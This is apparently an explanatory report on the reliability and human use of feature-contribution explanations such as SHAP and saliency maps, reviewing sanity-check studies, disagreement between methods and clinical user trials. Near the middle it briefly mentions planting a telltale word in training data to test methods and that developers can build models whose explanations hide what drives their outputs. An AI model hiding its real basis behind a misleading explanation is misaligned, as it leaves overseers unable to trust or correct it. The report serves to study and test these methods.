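- Spurious features: does the output respond to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

A contribution of zero, like a positive one, does not show how the output would change if the feature's value changed. The output may be at its baseline for the patient's value and still be changing steeply there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, but the values alone do not justify that conclusion.

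A guarantee must hold even for the worst possible model, and contributions may be more informative for real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the contributions could predict the change. For recourse and spurious features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, probably because they describe the model near the case being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing.

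Despite the theorem, the +12 for earlier admissions in the nurse's list is still a correct share of the gap between 38% and 15%, under the Shapley rule and the chosen baseline. But if she wants to know what the model would predict with one admission fewer, the analyst should change that number and run the model again, as for an ICE curve. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated runs, though they can take a lot of computation when several features change at once. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would find more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This calculation assumes that the output never changes too abruptly.

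### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

Some heat maps have a more basic flaw, which is that they do not reflect what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

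Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines these maps with Grad-CAM's to bring out details such as a tiger cat's stripes, also barely changed. Those stripes may reflect the photograph more than the network. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, a program that uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

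Randomising the network's top layers scrambled the signs of the Integrated Gradients contributions almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from its baseline value. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have accepted it as a reasonable explanation, even though the layers had been randomised.

Other researchers then questioned the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures may come from the images and tasks used in the tests, not from the methods. A poor score is therefore a reason to investigate. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps of random noise score very well because they have nothing in common before and after the model is randomized, so a good score is weak evidence for a method.

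Researchers still run these tests on new methods, with very different results. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised three layers of an image network and found that a new method, SplitLRP, ranked the pixels almost identically before and after, with a correlation of about 1.00. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised all the weights to test another new method, SEAMS. The regions SEAMS highlighted before and after overlapped by only about 4% on average across 100 images, even though its maps can look like edge drawings, which would have suggested little change.

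### When explanations disagree

Analysts who apply two explanation methods to the same model output often get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often encountered disagreements. One described a refused loan where two explanations differed on whether a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal or weighed against it.

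Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses about how to resolve such conflicts described either an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or no way of deciding.

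Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the example of the ward's beds and nurses, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divided the credit differently, although both calculations were correct. Sarpong and Commey advise analysts to check first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, with the same baseline and the same treatment of absent features, and then to measure the sampling error. A difference is a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

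More recent studies have looked for specific causes. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on text classifiers and found that the methods systematically favored certain words and positions, which could make two methods differ whatever the text means. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands. LIME seemed less affected than SHAP, but its scores for the same person already varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, which may have hidden the effect.

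Changing the model can change the contributions as much as changing the explanation method. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions can have substantially different contributions. The contributions were mostly similar for models of the same type, but often differed between types, such as trees and linear models. The two kidney formulas show how such differences can arise when features are correlated.

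In *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) applied SHAP to four models of similar accuracy that identified people who had had a heart attack, using data on 1,500 people. Body mass index ranked third in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. For the same person, LIME showed alcohol consumption counting towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Each list may be faithful to its own model, but a doctor who saw only one could mistake the rank of body mass index for a medical finding.

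### Choosing, testing or replacing the explanation

Defenders of contributions accept many of these limits but think that analysts can work within them. Chen and colleagues' reply is to fit the calculation to the question. Extended to the other problems in this section, their advice would look like this:

| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model's formula use for this patient? | Interventional contributions |
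| Which measurements carry information about the output, whether or not the model uses them? | Conditional contributions |
| What would the model predict if this value were different? | A new run of the model with that value |
| What would happen to the patient if this value were different? | A medical study or a causal model |

Analysts can also report how stable their explanations are. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published studies, which includes the baseline, the number of samples, the random seeds and at least one measure of stability. Salih and colleagues recommend a score based on how much the order of the features changes as the analyst removes the top ones from the model. Thackshanaramana B offers a score that predicts whether different types of model would agree on the explanation of a particular case. Analysts can use these measures to detect unreliable explanations,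 but not to confirm that stable ones, such as the extremely stable maps from Guided Backpropagation, are correct.

A stronger check is to test the method on a model with a known fault. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text. Researchers plant a telltale word in the training examples, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the method ranks that word near the top. They then know the right answer, which they almost never do with an ordinary model. But a method that finds a single planted word may still miss a subtler fault, such as reliance on a combination of features. Developers can also deliberately build models whose explanations hide what their outputs are really based on.

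The remaining option is a model that people can read directly. The readable pneumonia model built by Caruana and colleagues also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but doctors could see its asthma term, and the developers could correct or delete it. Readability left no doubt about how the model used asthma, but it did not prevent the mistake, and someone who knew medicine still had to notice that the term was wrong. Readability also would not settle how to share credit between two copies of a kidney result.

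Language models are much harder to make readable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that post hoc methods cannot guarantee a faithful explanation because models are not ordinarily trained to support one. Hiding a word, for example, has the same weakness as covering part of an image, because the model may never have seen such an input. Their company, Guide Labs, built explanations into the training of Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. It was trained on texts with hidden words, so a missing word is a familiar input. Just before the output, a layer expresses the model's internal state as a sum of concepts from a library of over 33,000, plus a remainder. Each concept's contribution to the next word's score is therefore an exact part of the calculation, and developers can strengthen or weaken a concept to change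 what the model writes.

This design reduced performance slightly, but the reduction did not grow in larger models. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole network. The concept names can also be misleading. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its contribution would still be numerically correct, but a user reading the label would not know that gender had affected the output.

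## What domain users understand and where they get lost

When researchers report that users understood an explanation, they may mean that the users read the chart correctly, that they understood the model, or that they liked the explanation and found it helpful. A user can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the nurse sees at once from the 71-year-old man's chart that his two earlier admissions have the longest bar, and she says the chart is very helpful. She may still not know what the model would predict if he had been admitted only once.

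Researchers can test whether people can read a chart by asking which bar is longest or whether a feature raised the predicted risk. Asking people to predict the model's output for a new case tests whether they understand the model. Many studies instead ask people to rate their own understanding, which measures only how well they think they understand.

### Clinicians who read the charts correctly

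Some clinicians interpret SHAP values correctly almost every time. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) studied 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians using a tool that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians saw data from real patients on the tool's screen, with and without SHAP values. Each made eight assessments, and they interpreted the values correctly in 235 of the 240, or 98%. All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values, and in every assessment they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had reached its result.

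The 98% score measures how well people read the charts, while the unanimous report of better understanding is the clinicians' own judgement. The score is good evidence against a general claim that medical staff cannot use contribution charts, but it comes from only 30 people, and its significance depends on how hard the questions were. In the house-price experiment by Collaris and colleagues, people were far better at finding the most important features than at telling whether a feature raised or lowered the price.

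Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. A model had used seven blood values to predict the risk that a heart failure patient was about to deteriorate. Each participant saw this prediction explained in three ways: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and an if-then rule from Anchors. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and 14 made at least one positive comment about how it helped them understand the prediction.

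Seven of the 15 also made remarks showing confusion about SHAP. One cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A short explanation of the labels and units cleared this up, and most participants then called the chart intuitive. But the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation before asking about it, and a doctor on a busy ward may have nobody to ask. Six participants also mistook the three alternative scenarios in the counterfactual table for measurements over time.

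These interviews show what clinicians liked and what confused them, but not whether they could predict the model's output for another patient. Each participant saw only one example of each explanation. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, which may have attracted people interested in digital health.

Other clinical studies have similar gaps. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), contributions raised clinicians' ratings of their own understanding (mean agreement 0.74) more than counterfactuals (0.55) or rules (0.52) did. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations, and those who used them more tended to be more satisfied, but the researchers did not test whether the nurses interpreted the feature rankings correctly.

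A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), found that 25 of the 33 studies that measured understandability reported a benefit. Many of them relied on ratings of how clear the explanation was. One of the remaining studies compared how well clinicians understood six types of output with how well they thought they did, and the two often differed.

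### Knowing which features matter without knowing why

XALIGN is an interface that displays SHAP and LIME contributions together with if-then rules from the same model. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) tried it with two visualisation experts and a specialist in meteorological data. The model classified events by whether a weather model and observations both showed ice in the clouds. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure.

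All three participants said the reasons were harder to work out than the list of important features, and interactions between features seem to have contributed. The meteorological specialist, who knew the subject best but had less experience with explanation methods, had more trouble connecting the rules to the contributions. With three participants, the study cannot show how common these problems are. The participants also rated their own understanding, after a guided introduction to the tool.

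*LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) directly tested how well people understood a model. It asked members of the public to imagine buying a house with the help of a model that classed houses as low or high in value. Participants saw a house, its predicted class and an explanation, then had to say how the model would class a similar house. The researchers recruited 114 people and analysed the answers of the 86 who passed attention checks.

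| Explanation | Agreement with "I understand how the prediction was made" (1–5) | Score for predicting the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 8.56 |

With the feature-importance chart, people felt they understood the model better than with no explanation, but they predicted its output less accurately. They liked the chart's simplicity but found it hard to judge what value of a feature would change the prediction, or how a feature's importance related to the house's predicted class.

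This result may not apply to SHAP charts. LEAFAGE calculates the size of each feature's importance but drops its sign, so a reader can't tell whether a large living area counted for or against a high value. The students Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested did predict a model's outputs better with signed contributions, although only for very small models. Adhikari and colleagues also suspect that their test was too simple to measure understanding well.

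In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave ten machine-learning novices and ten experts a program for building models without writing code. Sixteen of the 20 successfully generated and analysed a KernelSHAP explanation of one case, 18 did so with a partial dependence curve, and all 20 did so with a ranking of features for the whole model. The difference between 16 and 18 is too small to show that KernelSHAP is harder than the partial dependence curve, and success also depended on operating the software.

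Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts, who were more likely to find them incomplete or short of detail. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The study's trust questionnaire also had weak internal consistency, meaning answers to related questions did not agree well enough to give a reliable score.

### Reading more into a chart than it contains

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted disease risk from features such as blood glucose and body mass index. The researchers used simple models whose explanations were exactly faithful, so they could attribute any mistakes to the participants.

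Participants judged two statements about each of four explanations as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation contained the answer to only one of its two statements. One explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. It showed whether glucose was the most important feature, and 68% of participants judged statements of this kind correctly. It did not show whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not indicate the direction of a feature's effect, but most participants still judged such statements true or false.

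A coloured map of how the prediction changed with two features was easier to read, and participants' answers were 85% correct. They were 53% correct with counterfactuals and 50% correct with the model's own formula or decision tree, while random guessing would have been about 33% correct. Participants spotted the unanswerable statement most often when the explanation was a counterfactual, but even then only 39% did so. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of each participant's eight questions, yet on average they chose it less than twice.

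Skill with ordinary graphs did not help. Participants who scored higher on a graph-literacy test did slightly worse on the answerable questions. People with more education did somewhat better on both kinds of question.

These participants were laypeople. A doctor might know from medical training which way body mass index affects a disease, but that would not necessarily help, because the question was about the model, which could have learned something different. The nurse's chart does show direction, but the +12 for two earlier admissions is easy to misread as showing what the model would predict with fewer admissions, which contributions generally cannot show.

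### Data scientists misread the tools too

Testing data scientists helps show whether a lack of technical training is the main obstacle. Kaur, Nori and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), using SHAP and a tool that displays a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. They first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company examining an income model trained on US census data.

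The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average in the dataset, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One participant saw that 38 had the strongest positive influence, could not say why, and decided it made sense. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

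Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools, and asked them to describe what the score axis represented in a chart of one prediction. 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% were partly right, and 23.4% just repeated the axis title. The remaining 54.6% did not understand it, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions or the actual outcomes. These percentages combine both tools, but SHAP users did worse than GAM users on multiple-choice questions about the charts and reported more mental effort.

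About half of those surveyed saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but they were just as confident in the explanations and rated the model equally ready for use.

Training helped to some extent. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Most domain users lack that experience, but they may notice a medically absurd result that a data scientist would miss. The census task gave participants little chance to use domain knowledge.

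The survey and the sepsis study seem to contradict each other, probably in part because their questions differed in difficulty. Kaur and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words what an axis measured, whereas a nurse can find the longest bar in a chart without knowing what a SHAP value is. Differences in the charts and participants may also have contributed.

### Where readers get lost

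Readers in these studies had trouble with units, baselines, and the meaning of features. They also had trouble deciding what to do with the result and judging how much they had understood.

The units on a chart's axis can confuse users. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants complained that the values were "just written on the plot with no context". Another understood log-odds in general but not SHAP values, and assumed there must be a good reason for showing them because the tool was so popular. Many also didn't notice that axis ranges differed between charts, so they misjudged how much each feature had contributed. Log-odds are also hard to read because bars of equal length can represent different changes in risk.

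Clinicians may also compare a result with a different baseline from the one in the chart. SHAP usually compares the patient with an average over other patients, who may all be ill. Doctors usually judge a blood result against the normal range or the patient's previous result, and several participants in the heart failure study asked for these comparisons. One wanted normal ranges on the SHAP chart, and another pointed out that a steep rise often matters more than a single value.

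Suppose the normal range for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, ends at 1.2 and the average in a heart failure clinic is 1.6. A patient with 1.3 has an abnormal result, but the chart may show it lowering her predicted risk because the baseline is the clinic average, which is worse. A doctor who doesn't know this could reasonably think the model had made a mistake. The evidence for this problem is indirect, since the interviews recorded what clinicians asked for, not whether they misread the baseline.

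The features themselves may mean little to domain users. The heart failure study gave SHAP an advantage here, because the researchers recruited only people who routinely interpreted the seven blood values. The cloud model in XALIGN had 32 features, including the skewness of the cloud ice content and the area in pixels of a box drawn around each event. A meteorologist knows what cloud ice is, but the size of the box depends partly on how the researchers prepared the data.

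Familiar names can cause problems too. In the census data, "Education" and "EducationNum" held the same information, so the importance of education was split between two bars. Only three of the 11 data scientists noticed. Kaur and colleagues had also divided one type of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt", and only one participant noticed.

Even a reader who understands every bar may not know what to do next. In the heart failure study, though, 12 of the 15 participants said something positive about how they could act on the SHAP chart, and one cardiologist would have used it when deciding on medication doses. This enthusiasm is partly a reason for concern, because SHAP does not show what a treatment would do, as the asthma and pneumonia example shows. Participants saw the danger more clearly in the counterfactuals. One warned that a scenario with higher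 haemoglobin might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment.

People are also poor judges of what they have not understood. Xuan and colleagues relate this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to feel they understand a subject much more deeply than they do. Participants who read the bar chart correctly were more confident than those who misread it, and Kaur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between reading accuracy and confidence. But for statements that the bar chart could not settle, people who gave a wrong answer were more confident than those who recognised that they could not know. Low confidence may therefore reveal that a reader is struggling with an unfamiliar axis, but a reader's confidence is unlikely to reveal a mistaken inference from a chart that seems easy.

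### Questions that contributions do not answer

A user may also get lost because the chart shows something other than what she wanted to know. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a "question bank" of users' questions about AI systems. They started with categories of questions that existing explanation methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers and other specialists at IBM about the users of their products. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the original categories.

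The table applies the nine categories to the nurse's patient, using illustrative questions. In Liao and colleagues' scheme, feature contributions to a single prediction answer only "Why?", while a ranking of features across the whole model answers only "How?".

| Category | What the nurse might ask | Do contributions answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is his risk 38%? | Yes, compared with the baseline |
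| How | How does the model work in general? | Partly, if combined into an overall ranking |
| Why not | Why isn't his risk low, as I expected? | Not directly |
| What if | What would it be with one admission fewer? | No |
| How to be that | What would have to change for his risk to be low? | No |
| How to still be this | How much could his results change before he left the high-risk group? | No |
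| Input | Which patients did the model learn from? | No |
| Output | How should I use this figure? | No |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | No |

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. Users rarely asked the questions about hypothetical changes, perhaps because few commercial products could answer them. Questions about performance also ranked low, which surprised the researchers. "Why?" and "Why not?" often ranked at the top. People usually asked them after an unexpected result, when they wanted to know why the model had not produced the output they expected.

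One interviewee described a LIME explanation for a product that the model predicted would sell badly. LIME attributed this to the boot cut, but the interviewee wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference. Contributions could come closer to answering such a question if the analyst used the case the user expected as the baseline, as in the explanation that compares an ore-grinding machine's new pressure with its previous setting. But the software would need the user's expectation as an input, and most systems have no way to collect it.

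Of the 46 questions outside the original categories, Liao and colleagues judged 22 too specific to particular products. They added five forms of question based on the other 24. Users wanted to know how the system would change over time, what its terms meant, and why it used a particular feature or type of data. Some also wanted to know about other people's experience with the system, which a contribution chart doesn't show. The researchers call this a social explanation.

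The question bank is based on what designers at one company said about their users, and most of the products supported high-stakes work. Its numbers therefore cannot show how often nurses or plant operators ask each question. Matching methods to questions is also a matter of judgement, although four other experts reviewed the matches. The matches are still useful for checking an explanation before testing it on people, because training in how to read a bar chart will not help a nurse who wants to ask "What if?".

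### What "abstract" means in this evidence

Users and researchers sometimes describe contribution charts as too abstract. The bars themselves don't seem to be the problem, since clinicians in the heart failure study found them quick to read. Concrete values alone don't make an explanation clear either. Counterfactuals give actual blood results, but laypeople read them less accurately than a bar chart, and one cardiologist objected that a sodium level in the table was incompatible with life.

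The quantity being shown is abstract. A contribution is part of the difference between two outputs of a model, and clinicians do not use that quantity elsewhere in their work. Some do not want to learn about it. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026) reports two studies in which participants were interested in the output but not in the model. One resident physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." A designer of clinical software told Liao and colleagues that doctors needed help with everything around a treatment decision more than an explanation of how the system reached its recommendation.

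Part of this difficulty is easy to remove. The nurse can learn in a minute that +12 means 12 percentage points of predicted risk, starting from the hospital's average. But she still won't know from the chart whether a phone call would help keep the man out of hospital.

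## Whether contribution explanations improve decisions

A nurse can read a contribution chart correctly and still choose the wrong patients to call. The hospital bought the readmission model to help her make that choice, so an explanation should ideally help with it too. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) notes that earlier experiments had mostly tested interpretability, trust and satisfaction, and that few had measured how well people decided.

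### How the trials work

Researchers need three conditions to measure what an explanation adds. In a readmission trial, for example, one group of nurses would choose which patients to phone from the patients' records alone. A second group would also see the model's predicted risks, and a third would see the records, the risks and the feature contributions. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the predictions, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the explanations.

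If a trial has only the first and third groups, the nurses with explanations may do better simply because the model predicts readmission better than they do. Other trials leave out the first two groups. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* describes one that compared simpler and more complex explanations. Nobody in that trial saw a prediction without an explanation, so it could not show whether any of the explanations was better than none.

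*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) used all three conditions in an experiment with photographs of food. It also counted correct answers separately for questions where the simulated AI gave an incorrect explanation, because an overall score can hide over-reliance.

Some researchers put each person through all the conditions. This takes fewer participants, which helps when they are busy doctors, but people may do better in the last condition just because they have practiced. The timing of the AI's advice also matters. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), people who answer before seeing the advice may be better prepared to judge it, but they may also cling to their first answer and engage less with the AI.

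### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many people take it as a success when users follow a model more often. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Users who see only its answers follow 85% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 92% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always gives the correct one, so the results are:

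| | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 68 of 80 | 73.6 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 78% | 88.6% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 78.6% |

The explanations raise users' agreement with the model by 10.6 percentage points but their accuracy by only 0.6. Users reject fewer of the model's correct answers, which raises accuracy by 5.6 points, but they also accept more of its wrong answers, which lowers it by 5. They would have been more accurate, at 80%, if they had followed the model every time.

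If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and users follow a share *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{agreement}=ar+(1-a)w,\qquad \text{accuracy}=ar+(1-a)(1-w)$$

The two formulas differ only in the last term, which covers the cases where the model is wrong. Suppose the same users get a worse model, right in only 60 cases out of 100, and react to its explanations in the same way. Agreement rises from 71% to 85.2%, while accuracy falls from 71% to 65.2%. A trial that uses a very accurate model can therefore make a harmful explanation look harmless.

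*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) argues that users who accept everything an accurate system suggests score well but are merely complying. Researchers want appropriate reliance, which means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, users can follow the model partway. Researchers measure how far they go with the weight of advice:

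$$\text{WoA}=\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1-m}$$

Here *p*₁ is the user's first estimate, *p*₂ is the estimate after seeing the advice, and *m* is the model's estimate. If the nurse first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees the model's 38% and settles on 29%, she has moved halfway and the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its figure. The weight is negative if she moved away from the model's estimate and above 1 if she moved past it. The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the model's, because the denominator is then close to zero, so researchers usually leave those cases out.

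The weight of advice has the same flaw as agreement. If a typing error leads the model to predict a risk of 6% and the nurse lowers her estimate from 30% to 12%, the weight is 0.75, even though her first estimate was closer to the truth.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore check whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the user's first one. If it was, moving towards the model counts as appropriate reliance and not moving towards it as under-reliance. If it was not, moving towards the model counts as over-reliance. This is an improvement, but the classification depends on the direction of the move, not on whether the user's final estimate is more accurate. Suppose the true value is 210, the user's first estimate is 200 and the model's is 215. If the user then changes their estimate to 225, they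 are closer to the model than before, so the move counts as appropriate reliance even though their error has grown from 10 to 15.

### SHAP compared with a placebo

A chart might help people just by making them look at a case for longer, whatever its bars show. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested for this by giving some participants a placebo, a bar chart of random importance scores. They recruited 796 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

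Each participant saw ten pairs of charts. Each pair explained two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The participant had to say which model would be more accurate in the real world. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Depending on the group, the charts showed SHAP values, random scores, or the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso). All the charts had the same design.

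| Chart | Correct with 19 features | Correct with 8 more features | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

SHAP did best overall at 61.6%, 6.8 points ahead of the placebo. Without the placebo, a reader would probably have compared SHAP with the 50% expected from guessing and put the benefit at 11.6 points. The placebo group may have beaten 50% by choosing the model with the lower displayed error, which was correct in six of the ten pairs with the larger set of features. The ridge weights, which come from a model many researchers consider readable, did 13.5 points worse than random scores on the same pairs.

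This experiment tested feature contributions, but participants had to choose between two models, which is a developer's task, not a nurse's. They were also laypeople, and every group saw some kind of chart, so no group saw the model's output alone.

### How much of the gain comes from the output

Nicolson and colleagues tested whether adding an explanation to a model's estimate helped professionals. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images without help, again at least a day later with the model's estimate, and a third time with the estimate and an explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation added, but the second drop was not statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better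 by copying its estimates.

The model compares parts of an image with parts of its training images, and users saw heat maps marking the matching regions rather than feature contributions. The experiment is therefore evidence about explanations in general, and only indirectly about SHAP charts.

Individual results also varied widely around the average. With explanations, six of the ten participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The latter, whose error rose by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

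Age and experience did not predict who would benefit. People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, with a correlation of −0.74 between their rating and the change in their error, but the participant whose error rose most had called the explanations interesting. The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was statistically significant. Confidence showed a small, significant rise. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of these changes. A study of ten people could also easily miss a modest benefit.

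Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, tested SHAP on a decision that doctors face in practice. Ten lung cancer specialists and ten other oncologists each assessed ten patients who had received immunotherapy, and predicted whether the treatment had controlled the disease, meaning that the cancer shrank or stayed stable. They predicted first from the clinical data and any available images, then again after seeing the model's output with SHAP charts, which tutorial videos had taught them to read. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%.

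The trial didn't test the model's prediction without the SHAP explanation, so the prediction alone could account for the whole gain. The gain is also less impressive given how many patients had the disease under control. They made up 65 of the 100, so a doctor who answered "yes" for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. The doctors mostly became more optimistic with the tool. They correctly identified 87% of the patients who responded to treatment, up from 72%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that their correct "no" answers fell slightly, from about 20 to about 17 out of a possible 70.

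They also had trouble telling good advice from bad. Overall they adopted 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions, but the specialists also followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones and the other oncologists 63.6%. The two groups agreed with each other much more once they had the tool, but two doctors who follow the same model will agree more whether or not it is right.

### Which standard counts as correct

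When experts disagree about the right answer, the measured benefit of an explanation depends on whose answers the researchers count as correct. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. An AI helped them either from the start or only when they reviewed their own finished work, with or without explanations.

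The explanations included feature contributions from DeepLIFT, a method that compares a neural network's activity with its activity on a reference input. These contributions showed which signals, such as breathing or pulse, had led the AI to mark an arousal. But the scorers also saw the AI's confidence at every moment and the threshold it used, so the study does not isolate the effect of the contributions.

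Kraft and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a scorer finds most of the true arousals and makes few false marks. Because each condition used a different recording, they divided the scorers' average by the AI's own score on that recording:

| Condition | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, output only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Review, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
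| From the start, output only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

In the review condition, the ratio of the scorers' F1 score to the AI's was about 30% higher with explanations, which is the study's main result in favour of them. But the scorers' own F1 score was only about 13% higher. The rest of the difference came from the AI doing worse on the recording that came with explanations. When the AI helped from the start, the scorers' own score was lower with explanations, and the ratio was higher only because the AI's score was lower by a larger proportion. Dividing by the AI's score is a sensible way to allow for difficult recordings, but it assumes that the same recordings are difficult for people and the AI.

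These scores also measure how well the scorers matched the clinic's original marks, and the AI had learned from marks of this kind. The researchers built a second standard from the unaided marks of all eight scorers and the clinic's expert, who agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance. By this standard, the average F1 score in the review conditions was 0.57 both with and without AI help. With help, scorers found 84% of the arousals instead of 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%.

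Explanations seem to have made the AI more persuasive, since scorers generally added more of its suggestions when they could see the reasons for them. One scorer reported that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but only 35% of its marks were correct by the consensus standard. This scorer's false marks rose from 156 to 236 after the AI's help.

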